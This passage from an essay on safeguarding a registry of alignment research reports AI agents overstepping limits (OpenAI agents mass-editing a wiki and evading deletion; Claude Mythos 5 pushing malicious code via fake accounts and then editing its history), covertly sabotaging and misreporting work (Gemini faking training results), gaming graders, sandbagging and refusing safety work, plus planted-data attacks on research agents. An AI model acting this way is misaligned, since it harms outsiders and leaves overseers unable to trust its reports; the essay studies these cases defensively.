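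Gyevnár and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the audit. Such an attacker could defeat the check on related datasets by planting several that agree with one another. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted an invented evaluation metric, with no instructions to the agent, and it made the attacker's preferred option the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Tagging information with its provenance preserved the quality of the research, but attackers could get around the tags in a similar way, by placing the planted material on several sites.

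A check also fails if the evidence it returns is false. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the output of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables intact. On 118 tasks, GPT-based agents' success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. In a separate controlled test, agents that had received a false value retried or reviewed their work. They were right 95 times out of 96 with clean evidence, but wrong all 96 times when all the relevant evidence was false.

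False alarms would be a problem for a large registry. In three of the 150 audit runs (2.0%), the agent advised against using a genuine dataset because it contained real statistical oddities. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 5.7%. If 16 of the example registry's 1,600 entries had planted data and the audit performed as it did in the experiment, it would flag about 12 of those entries and 32 genuine ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Acting on a flag from any of three agents would catch more planted data but could roughly triple the false alarms.

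All the topics were social or technical questions with tabular data. Agents may have firmer expectations in the natural sciences, though altered data there could be harder for a non-specialist to spot.

Newer models have since replaced the three that the researchers tested and may do better. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 met about 90% of the integrity criteria for its own research papers, compared with about 65% for Claude Opus 4.8. But an agent can be careful about its own work and still trust other people's data.

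Whether an agent notices planted data may depend as much on the task as on the model. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a test in which agents reviewed a manuscript whose results all ended in the same digit. Only Claude Code with Opus 4.7 noticed. The same combination flagged a problem in only 4.7% of runs in the July experiment, where its task was to answer a research question. One review task is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent can miss planted data because nobody has asked it to look.

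As of December 2026, there appears to be no replication of the July experiment or published reply to it. A curator could instead test current models on the registry's own data. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes inserting known errors into a research paper, then having a program compare the claims an auditor flags with the list of altered ones. The same method would work with private copies of registry tables.

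### An altered table in an alignment registry

Suppose the team behind entry 0412 tested two detectors on its 800 transcripts. The linear probe flagged 36 of the 400 deceptive transcripts. A monitor, which is a language model that reads each transcript, flagged 364. Both had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

An attacker downloads the table of results, swaps the names of the two detectors and attaches the copy to a new entry, number 1187. In the README, the attacker claims to have corrected a labelling mistake in the original. The new entry marks the probe as "worked" and the monitor as "failed", so one edit has created both a false success and a false dead end. A research agent then puts the table through the audit:

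1. **Referencing papers.** A technical report cites the original table, and nothing cites the copy. But small experiments often have no citations, so this is weak evidence. The agent might also credit the copy with the original's citation, as one agent did in the experiment.
2. **Social markers.** Few people are likely to have downloaded either table. If the attacker downloads the copy 200 times, it will look like the more trusted version.
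3. **Statistical anomalies.** The agent finds nothing, because every number is genuine. Tao and Yin's tests included swapped labels of this kind, which a check on the size of the numbers can't catch.
4. **Related datasets.** The agent finds the original and sees that the tables disagree about which detector worked. This is the most useful check, but it doesn't show which table is right, and the README offers a plausible explanation. Other experiments on linear probes could settle the question, unless the attacker planted those too.
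5. **Caution about poisoning.** The agent considers whether someone would gain from the change, such as a company that sells probes. A signed history would confirm that entry 0412 came first, but an honest correction would also come later and reverse the result.

The audit would probably raise an alarm, but the agent could still flag the genuine table as the false one. A curator could check which table is right by rerunning both detectors on ten randomly chosen deceptive transcripts. If the original table is right, the probe should flag about one and the monitor about nine, and the chance that the probe flags more than half of the ten is less than one in 10,000.

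The curator can rerun the probe on the transcripts, whereas nobody can rerun several years of traffic stops, one of the topics in the July experiment. But the rerun requires the genuine transcripts and a genuine copy of the probe. If the attacker has replaced the probe's saved file with the monitor and kept the probe's name, the rerun will reproduce the false result.

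## Misaligned AI systems with permission to write

If a research agent such as R-17, which wrote entry 0412, were misaligned, it could file a false entry in the normal course of its job. It already has an account, and curators expect it to file entries, whereas an outsider who alters a table still has to get the altered copy into the registry. R-17 also writes the code and saves the logs that a curator would use to check its work.

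A misaligned AI system could also file many entries. Fifty copies that each wrote four entries a day would double the 1,600-entry example registry in eight days. Copies of one model tend to agree, so they could support one another's false entries without planning to. The AI system that reviews the entries might also run on the same model.

The worry that such a system would corrupt a registry depends on four premises:

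1. The system can write to the registry.
2. It has some reason to distort the record.
3. It can produce errors that reviewers miss.
4. The errors last long enough to change what people research or deploy.

The evidence is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the second.

### Access to the record

Many research agents can already write to shared records. In the August 2026 study of alignment agents, the agents could add entries to the survey they all read. Agents may also write where their developers did not intend them to, as happened with a German wiki in 2026.

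*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 edits to DSEwiki, a programming wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They appear to have been answering a timed series of research questions, for which OpenAI meant them to read websites but not edit them. They used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results.

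OpenAI's agents made their first edits to the German wiki on 24 May. In the week from 16 June they made around 13,000, more than one a minute and far more than a volunteer could review. When an administrator began deleting pages, one agent made a backup page that it expected to survive longer. The edits nearly stopped after 22 June, and the last came on 2 July. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and described it as an instance of misalignment.

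The agents used more than 3,700 names, apparently to tell one another apart and not to fake a crowd. But a registry that gave each account one vote would have counted thousands of sources where there was only one. Even if each new account had a weight of only 0.2, the 3,700 names would have counted for as much as 740 established groups.

This event shows that agents can flood a shared resource and keep writing after someone objects. The agents were trading test answers, not trying to falsify alignment research, so the event isn't evidence that they wanted to mislead the resource's readers.

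### A reason to distort it

The simplest reason to distort a record is to finish a task, which seems to explain what happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5.

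In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

A software maintainer does much the same job as a registry's curator, so the Mythos 5 incident closely resembles a misaligned contributor trying to get a bad entry admitted. But Mythos 5 was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and nothing suggests that it was trying to falsify research. The conditions were also unusual. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution,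 which made the challenge very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake only partly explains the behavior, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it had good grounds for this. The researchers replayed the run in a simulation and gave the model up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

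The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, though they had no access to details of the training.

A research agent that reasoned in this way could submit a misleading entry without planning to deceive anyone. It could convince itself that a failed run was caused by a bug, leave the run out and mark its method as "worked". Asking the agent whether the entry was accurate might not reveal the problem, because its answer might not match what it had done.

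Newer Claude models behaved better. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this suspicion.

A system might also distort the record because it objects to the research. The nearest documented case of an AI system falsifying alignment research is of this kind and took place in a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the role of main research agent on a fictional alignment project. The team was using a training method that removes chosen concepts from a model's internal activity and planned to apply it to concepts related to introspection.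 In the scenario, Gemini had objected and the project lead had overruled it.

In one run, Gemini secretly changed the inputs so that the training removed nothing, then reported that the job had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked whether the summary had left out any local changes. If nobody had asked, a registry might have recorded, based on a real training run, that the team had applied the method and the concepts were still there. This would have wrongly marked the method as a dead end. In other runs, Gemini made up the measurements that the team expected, which could have led a registry to record a success that never happened.

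Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20. Ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered and told the team. These rates are a poor guide to normal use because Lynch and colleagues were looking for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and had refined this one partly by trying it on Gemini. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation.

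In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage when they tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company, though two Claude models often refused to take part in safety-related work. UK AISI has since built a larger test with 270 scenarios, which vary the purpose of the research and whether its subject is the model itself. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) points out that such tests can measure a model's willingness to sabotage only if the model can't tell that it is being tested.

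As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case outside a simulation of an AI system falsifying alignment research to mislead the people who rely on it. The 39 methods that a monitor flagged as cheating in the August study come closest, but those agents were competing for high scores, which is enough to explain their behaviour. It is also hard to determine agents' motives afterwards. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which analyses logs of automated alignment research at Arcadia Impact, notes that it is still unclear how far agents' recent unintended actions reflect underlying misalignment.

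### Errors that reviewers miss

A misaligned agent could corrupt an experiment so that the logs support a false entry, or it could run a sound experiment and report it falsely. Corrupting the experiment can be difficult. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes attempts to plant faults in machine-learning experiments and reports that most ideas failed at first. Changing a prompt or a learning rate usually changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusion. An AI system under close monitoring could not keep trying until something worked.

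False reports are easier to write, but a curator can catch many of them by comparing the entry with its logs.

A third option avoids both problems, at least for false dead ends. The agent can give a method a weak trial, with poor settings or too little training, and truthfully record that it failed. Every number in the entry will match the logs. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* (Ward et al., 2025) found that AI monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code but had more trouble detecting this kind of deliberate underperformance.

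Auditing the model instead of its entries may help. In one test by Anthropic, an auditor working with an AI agent identified the three models in a group of five that had been trained to commit sabotage. This was an easy case because Anthropic had not trained the three to hide what they were doing. Motivated reasoning could make bad actions harder for a monitor to catch, because each action comes with a plausible excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident at the company.

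Adding more reviewers helps much less if they share a model. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a given model would knowingly approve a certain kind of false entry. If three copies of that model review the entry, the chance that all three would approve it is still about 2%. With three models whose faults are unrelated, it would be

$$0.02^3 = 0.0008\%.$$

Real models are probably not that independent. In the replays of the July incident, six of seven models from two companies often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people.

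A misaligned contributor can also hide a few false entries among many good ones. Suppose that R-17 files 400 accurate entries and four false ones, and a curator checks 40 of the 404 at random. The chance of missing all four is

$$\frac{364 \times 363 \times 362 \times 361}{404 \times 403 \times 402 \times 401} \approx 66\%.$$

If the curator did find one, it would probably look like an honest mistake. A 1% error rate would even make R-17 seem unusually reliable, since by the earlier estimate about 7% of the "worked" entries in the example registry are false successes.

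### How long the errors last

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how false entries can become established in a shared store even when many contributors object. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems, and each accepted proof went into a library that all of them could read. They solved 37 problems correctly in about the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The technique for exploiting it spread through the library over the next 27 minutes, and the grader marked the remaining 34 problems as solved without valid proofs.

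Once the grader accepted a proof, the problem disappeared from the list of open work, so a false success stopped further research just as a false dead end would. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm, but they could not dispute or remove an entry, and nobody was monitoring the complaints channel. Another 62% never learned of the flaw.

Material left by one agent can also influence later agents. In AISI's July test, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. Such material may stay online for a long time before anyone notices it. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites after the report on the German wiki, though much of this is unconfirmed.

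Mathematicians can recheck a proof, but whether anyone can recheck an alignment entry depends on whether the research is empirical or conceptual, a distinction Carlsmith draws. In empirical alignment research, people can run experiments, make predictions and test rival explanations. Conceptual alignment research includes work on threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and they never get to see the right answer. Carlsmith considers the human record at this kind of evaluation fairly weak, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy and futurism tend to persist.

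Conceptual research can later become testable. Carlsmith counts early proposals for supervising AI systems through debate as conceptual, although researchers have since found ways to test some of those ideas. For a registry, it matters whether an entry can be tested before someone has to rely on it.

| Claim in the entry | How a curator could check it |
|---|---|
| A linear probe catches 9% of deceptive transcripts | Rerun the probe on the same transcripts |
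| The probe fails because long tasks spread deception over many steps | Predict its results on shorter tasks, then test the prediction |
| Debate will still expose false arguments when the debaters are far more capable than the judge | Test with today's models, then judge whether the result will carry over |
| Low rates of deception in tests justify giving agents access to a company's systems | Judge whether the tests resemble real use and how much the evidence supports |

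A false entry of the first kind could be exposed in an afternoon, but one of the last kind could remain in the registry for years, and a company might rely on it when deciding whether to deploy a system. The August study covered only measurable problems, and Anthropic left out harder ones such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Carlsmith also separates evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. When reviewers can't test a conclusion, they have to rely more on judging whether its author was trying to get the right answer. They often have good evidence that a human colleague was, but much less for an AI system. Conceptual entries give a misaligned contributor its best opportunity because reviewers have little besides trust in the author to judge them by.

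Empirical entries can be checked, but this only helps if someone does it, preferably with an agent built on a different model. False empirical entries can also make conceptual entries harder to judge. Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will improve the tools for judging conceptual work, such as interpretability and methods of supervision. If a misaligned system falsified the results on those tools, people would be judging its arguments with faulty tools.

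### Whether ordinary error matters more

Ordinary error may well be a larger problem than deliberate sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues' argument does not depend on sabotage, and several of the failures Carlsmith describes do not require scheming. An AI system may exploit a flaw in the grading or tell reviewers what they want to hear, or the reviewers may not know how to evaluate its work.

The available evidence also supports this view. Lee and colleagues found integrity defects in most of the AI-written papers they checked, whereas nobody has documented a deliberate attempt to corrupt alignment research outside a simulation. In the earlier estimate for the example registry, ordinary mistakes produced 224 false entries, so four more from a misaligned contributor would raise the total by less than 2%.

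But counting false entries understates the danger, because a misaligned system could choose which entries to falsify. Ordinary mistakes are spread across many subjects, while all four deliberate ones might concern the best methods for detecting deceptive AI systems. An honest contributor will also usually help correct a mistake, whereas Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity when challenged.

Much of the disagreement comes down to the second premise. Consider someone who is certain that a system can write to the registry, thinks there is a 5% chance that it has a reason to distort the record, and gives each of the last two premises a 50% chance if the earlier ones hold. The overall chance is then

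$$1 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25\%.$$

Someone who gave the second premise a 50% probability would get 12.5%. Current evidence is not enough to tell which figure is closer, because the systems most likely to recognise a test are also the hardest to measure.

A curator can act without knowing whether an error is accidental or deliberate, since comparing entries with their logs and rerunning experiments can expose both kinds. The suspected cause does affect which entries to check. Random checks suit ordinary mistakes, but a curator who also worries about misaligned contributors should reserve some reruns for methods that AI systems might have a reason to discredit, starting with those marked "failed" after a single trial.

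## Deciding who may write and what an entry must show

A false entry is easiest to stop before anyone has read it, but AI has made entries much quicker to write than to check. The preprint server arXiv has the same problem. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). A registry that wants to check its entries properly therefore has to decide who may file them, how many they may file and what evidence they must supply.

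### Identifying the contributor

arXiv used to accept an academic email address as proof that a new author belonged there. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, as Gault (2026) reports. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, goes further for its 2027 meeting. STOC requires every listed author to be human, named and fully responsible for the paper. A registry could apply the same rule to research agents by making one named person answerable for everything that R-17 files.

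Requiring authors to be named discourages some honest reports. An employee who knows that a company's safety method failed may not want their name on the entry. The registry could verify the person's identity privately and display a pseudonym, but it would then have to protect a list of real names.

Identity checks don't stop a real person from lying or an endorser from vouching for a friend. A list of papers doesn't prove that the person named as their author exists. SocArXiv, an archive of social science papers, warns in its *Moderation Policy* that mass-produced AI papers are often meant to create fictional identities.

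### Limiting how much each person can file

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators still spend time on them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were using a disproportionate share of that time, so other authors' papers could wait days or weeks.

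Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. This is probably because the limit restricts how many papers each person can submit, but not how many people can submit. If everyone kept to it, at least 21,000 people must have submitted papers in October. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, because each paper counts only toward the submitter's limit. The limit may still have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted in October without it.

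STOC allows each author at most five submissions. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026.

When a registry limits entries, the choice of whom to limit matters more than the exact number. The fifty copies of an agent that could double the example registry in eight days would need 16 months if each copy could file two entries a month, and 67 years if that limit applied to the one person responsible for them all.

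But a strict limit would undermine the registry's purpose, because contributors who can file only two entries a month will probably choose their successes. The developer of the *Negative Result Repository* recorded 18 failures in one session, which would take nine months to file at that rate. A registry could accept related failures as one batch and have a curator check a random sample.

Curators should also limit how often someone can resubmit a rejected entry. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that harmful training data could pass automated screening after repeated attempts. If a false entry had a 10% chance of passing on each independent attempt, it would have a 27% chance of passing within three attempts and 88% within twenty. Giving detailed reasons for a rejection would raise those chances because the contributor would learn what to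 change, but honest contributors need the reasons too.

### Declaring interests and AI use

Authors who submit to STOC must declare which reviewers are friends, relatives, former supervisors, colleagues or close collaborators, so that they do not judge the authors' papers. A registry needs the same declarations, plus one stating whether the contributor sells the method in the entry or competes with whoever does. For an entry by an AI system, the declaration should say whether the research concerned that system or another model from the same developer.

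STOC also requires authors to disclose any substantive use of AI, and suggests that every paper include a paragraph on the subject even if the authors used none. Without that paragraph, a reader can't tell whether the authors used no AI or forgot to mention it. A registry should ask for the model's exact name and version, because Lee and colleagues found large differences between models in how often their papers passed an integrity check. The name also lets readers see when agreeing entries came from the same model.

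Declarations take only a few minutes, but they can put honest contributors at a disadvantage, because admitting a financial interest may damage their credibility and hiding one has no consequence unless somebody finds out. Penalties help only if curators can prove a breach. arXiv now bans authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference, that they did not check AI-written text. Research integrity campaigners welcomed the ban, but Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports concerns about how arXiv can enforce it.

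### Freezing the plan before the results

A frozen plan states the hypothesis, the measure, the number of runs and the result that would count as failure. The contributor files it before the experiment and cannot change it afterwards. In the August 2026 study, Anthropic's agents likewise had to commit to a report before training. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for such plans in studies that use AI agents in place of human participants. These experiments are cheap and easy to repeat, so a researcher can run many versions and report only the best.

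*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras) shows how much a careful record can contain. Gringras tested six models under four scaffolds (the software that manages a model's work), scored 62,808 observations blind, and published the plan, code and data. One scaffold, which divides a task into parts and combines the answers, lowered the models' measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, but Gringras attributes 40% to 89% of that drop to the scaffold disrupting the test's format. An entry that gave only the 7.3 points would overstate the danger. The models' safety rankings also reversed completely between benchmarks, so an entry that called one model safer would mean little unless it named the benchmark.

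The main drawback of requiring plans is that much useful research is exploratory, and people often find a problem while looking for something else. A registry should admit such results without a plan but label them as exploratory.

Contributors can also cheat by running an experiment first and filing the plan afterward. This is easy in AI research, since a small training run may take half an hour. To prevent it, a curator could release some test data only after the contributor has filed the plan, though somebody has to create new data each time. Contributors can also file twenty plans and report only the one that worked. The registry can expose this by showing how many of a contributor's plans still have no results.

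### Code, logs and an explanation

The contributor should supply the code, the raw results and a log of every run, including abandoned ones. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a model that looked for faults did no better than chance until it could read the logs and code. The entry should also list the run that produced each number, which would let a program catch many of the misattributed results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

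Companies may refuse to publish code that reveals trade secrets, and some transcripts contain hazardous information. An outside auditor could inspect these files privately and publish a short report on which claims they support. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so the entry should list the auditor and who paid for the audit.

An entry with complete files can still describe a bad experiment. It may also rely on planted data, which the provenance audit by Gyevnár and colleagues flagged in only 77% of runs. A contributor who controls the computer can also invent the logs.

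STOC also tests whether authors understand their own work. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Authors may use AI to make the slides but not to give the talk.

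Watching such a video for every entry in the example registry would take 533 to 800 hours. STOC doesn't require its reviewers to watch the videos, and a registry could ask for an explanation only when an entry would change what many people do. The test would catch someone who filed an agent's output without reading it, but not a well-prepared liar. It would also count against a correct result that no human yet understands.

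### Grading the evidence

A single status can't show how well the evidence supports it, so a registry also needs evidence grades. The scale below is one possibility.

| Grade | What the entry must show | What a reader can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Statement | A claim and a responsible contributor | Treat it as a lead |
| 1: Traceable | Code, all logs and a named run for every number | Decide whether to repeat the experiment |
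| 2: Planned | The same, plus a frozen plan with every planned run accounted for | Use it to choose between projects |
| 3: Rerun | Somebody else ran the code and obtained the same result | Build on the code |
| 4: Replicated | A separate team confirmed the claim with its own code and new data | Rely on the claim within the tested scope |

Grades 3 and 4 catch different errors. If R-17 had read the wrong layer of the network for entry 0412, anyone who reran its code would repeat the mistake and get the same 9%. A team that wrote its own code would probably read the right layer and find the discrepancy.

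Each grade should apply to one claim and its stated scope, never to a contributor, because a contributor could earn the grade on easy questions. Contributors will still have a reason to file narrow, safe claims that are easy to replicate, and the grades can't show whether a claim was worth testing.

### Why "failed" needs more than a bare statement

On the error rates assumed earlier, 7% of the example registry's "worked" entries are false, compared with 24% of its "failed" entries. If a second team independently tried one of the failed approaches and also reported failure, the chance that the approach works would fall to

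$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3^2}{0.5 \times 0.3^2 + 0.5 \times 0.95^2} \approx 9\%.$$

So it takes about two independent failures to make a "failed" entry as reliable as a "worked" entry with one success behind it. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* calls for a minimum standard of competence, and the following fields would let a curator apply one:

- **A working control.** The same code should succeed somewhere it is expected to. For entry 0412, the contributor would show that the probe catches the kind of short factual lies on which it was trained.
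- **Enough data.** The probe flagged 36 of 400 deceptive transcripts, which rules out a detection rate of 20%. If it had flagged one of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 45%, and the probe might still be useful.
- **Effort.** The entry should list the settings that the contributor tried and the time spent on them.
- **Layer and scope.** Every "failed" entry should fill in these two fields, as entry 0412 does.
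- **A reason to try again.** The contributor should name a result or change that would justify another test.

A bare statement of failure could still enter the registry, but with the status "open" and a note that someone had tried the approach. This keeps the information without discouraging agents from working on the subject. The five extra fields will put some people off reporting failures. A dishonest research agent could also pass the control and still give the method a weak trial on the harder task.

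### Provisional entries and replication

A new entry should start as provisional. The registry could hide it until a curator has checked it, but this delays honest work. If the registry shows it immediately, an agent may copy the claim without the provisional label. One compromise is to show provisional entries but exclude them from counts of successful and failed attempts. The program that advises agents should also never return "avoid" because of a provisional failure.

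An entry would lose the label after an independent replication, but the registry has to define "independent". Two teams with different names may share a funder, a dataset and a model. The second team should at least write its own code and use new data, and the entry should list anything else the teams share. If the result depends on an AI agent's judgement, the second team should use an agent that runs on a different developer's model.

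Few entries will reach this stage. One person spending just one day on each of the 1,280 entries marked "worked" or "failed" would need more than five years, and a real replication often takes much longer. Shared software can reduce the work. For example, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that Anthropic has open-sourced the system its alignment agents used. It also says that Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A second team could confirm the original scores without answering that question, so the grade should not extend to models that have had such training.

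Failures will probably wait longest for confirmation, and readers will learn to ignore the label if it never expires. The registry could instead change a failure's status to "open" if nobody confirms it within a year, and reserve some of its replication budget for failures.

### How well AI reviewers judge safety research

AI reviewers could reduce these costs if they could judge alignment research well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted 93 human proposals, then wrote new proposals for those questions. Four researchers scored the new proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

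Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and that separated two proposals by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Human researchers would do so an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

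Newer models have not clearly improved. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found other new models near chance as well (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). But these low scores call for caution. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each answered it. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong also objected that neither the humans nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

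TASTE measures agreement about which proposals are promising, but a curator's main job is to find false claims about finished work. A model that does poorly on TASTE can still be good at finding those claims. AI reviewers are already useful for matching numbers to logs and references to papers, but a registry should not let them raise an evidence grade based on their opinion of a method.

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time. Among preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. Grades should therefore depend as far as possible on facts a curator can check, such as whether the logs are complete. Where judgement is unavoidable, two curators should grade the entry separately and then discuss it.

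### What an audit can find

Suppose that a curator audits 100 entries, chosen at random from the 1,600 in the example registry, and recognises every fault. If 2.4% of entries are faulty, which was the rate of flagged cheating in the August 2026 study, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.024)^{100} \approx 91\%.$$

If there is only one planted entry, the chance of finding it is

$$\frac{100}{1600} = 6.25\%.$$

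To have a 95% chance of including the planted entry, the curator would have to audit 1,520 of the 1,600.

Choosing some entries by importance works better. If 60 entries concern the detection of deceptive AI systems, the curator could audit all 60 and pick another 40 at random. The audit would be certain to include any planted entry on that subject. It would also have about a 62% chance of finding an ordinary fault among the random 40.

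An automatic check can cover every entry, but it will also flag many sound ones. Suppose that 1% of entries are bad and that the check catches 77% of them, with an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Entries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 16 | 12 |
| Sound | 1,584 | 79 |
| Total | 1,600 | 92 |

The total is 92 because of rounding. Only about 13% of the flagged entries are bad, so curators should use the flags just to choose which entries to read first. Even so, a flagged entry is 13 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random.

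A second check on the 92 flagged entries would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 13 flags, nine or ten of them correct. It would also let through two or three bad entries that the first check caught, in addition to the four that the first check missed.

### Curators who corrupt the registry

All these rules assume that the curators are honest, but curators can abuse their control. *The Case of Croatian Wikipedia*, a 2021 Wikimedia Foundation report, found that a group of administrators and editors had controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. They distorted articles to promote nationalist views and used their powers against editors who objected. The problem lasted for about seven years after Croatia's education minister publicly warned students in 2013 not to rely on the site.

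In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill compared the Croatian Wikipedia with those in closely related languages and linked its capture partly to a preference for informal, personal authority over formal rules. A new alignment registry might well start the same way, with a few researchers who know one another. It would also have far fewer readers than a national encyclopedia, so fewer people would be there to notice a slant.

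Adding a second curator protects the registry against some abuses but can make others easier. Suppose three of twelve curators favour one research agenda, and the registry assigns curators to each entry at random.

| Rule | Chance that the group can admit a bad entry | Chance that it can block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| One curator decides | 25% | 25% |
| Two must both agree | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Majority of three | 12.7% | 12.7% |

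Requiring two approvals keeps out the most false entries, but it nearly doubles the group's power to block research it dislikes. Requiring a majority of three curators roughly halves both risks compared with a single curator, but takes three times the labour. A sensible compromise is to have two curators review each entry and a third decide when they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority of three but needs the third curator less often.

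Random assignment also makes it harder to pressure the person who will decide, as Mythos 5 did to a software maintainer using fake accounts. Curators should serve fixed terms, publish their reasons and stay away from entries by their colleagues or direct competitors. An appeals panel should include people from outside the registry, because the editors who objected to the Croatian administrators could not easily overrule them from within. AI curators need similar rules, because if one model makes every decision, its preferences affect the whole registry, even if many copies share the work.

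### Keeping room for unpopular research

Strict admission rules can exclude good research even if no curator is biased. Endorsement requirements favour people who already know someone in the field, and a large laboratory can produce full logs more easily than a student. Submission limits can also disadvantage newcomers. ICLR, a major machine learning conference whose submissions tripled to 60,000 for 2027, allows most authors 20 papers but limits "new authors", meaning people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field, to one. The limit may be a reasonable response to a flood of submissions, but a registry with a similar rule would receive the fewest entries from the people most likely to disagree with its established contributors.

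The danger is greater in alignment because researchers disagree about which approaches make sense at all. A curator who considers an agenda hopeless may demand more evidence for its successes than for its failures. AI reviewers trained to match the preferences in TASTE could have the same bias, since the test rewards agreement with experienced researchers.

Some remedies cost little. The registry can admit grade 0 entries without judging whether the idea is promising, and let newcomers post a public plan instead of getting an endorsement. It can publish rejected entries in a separate list with the reasons, so that outsiders can check whether one agenda is rejected more often than others with similar evidence. It can also ask someone sympathetic to an agenda to review an entry that marks that agenda as "failed". Other remedies cost more, such as paying for the computing time a small group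 needs to replicate its result.

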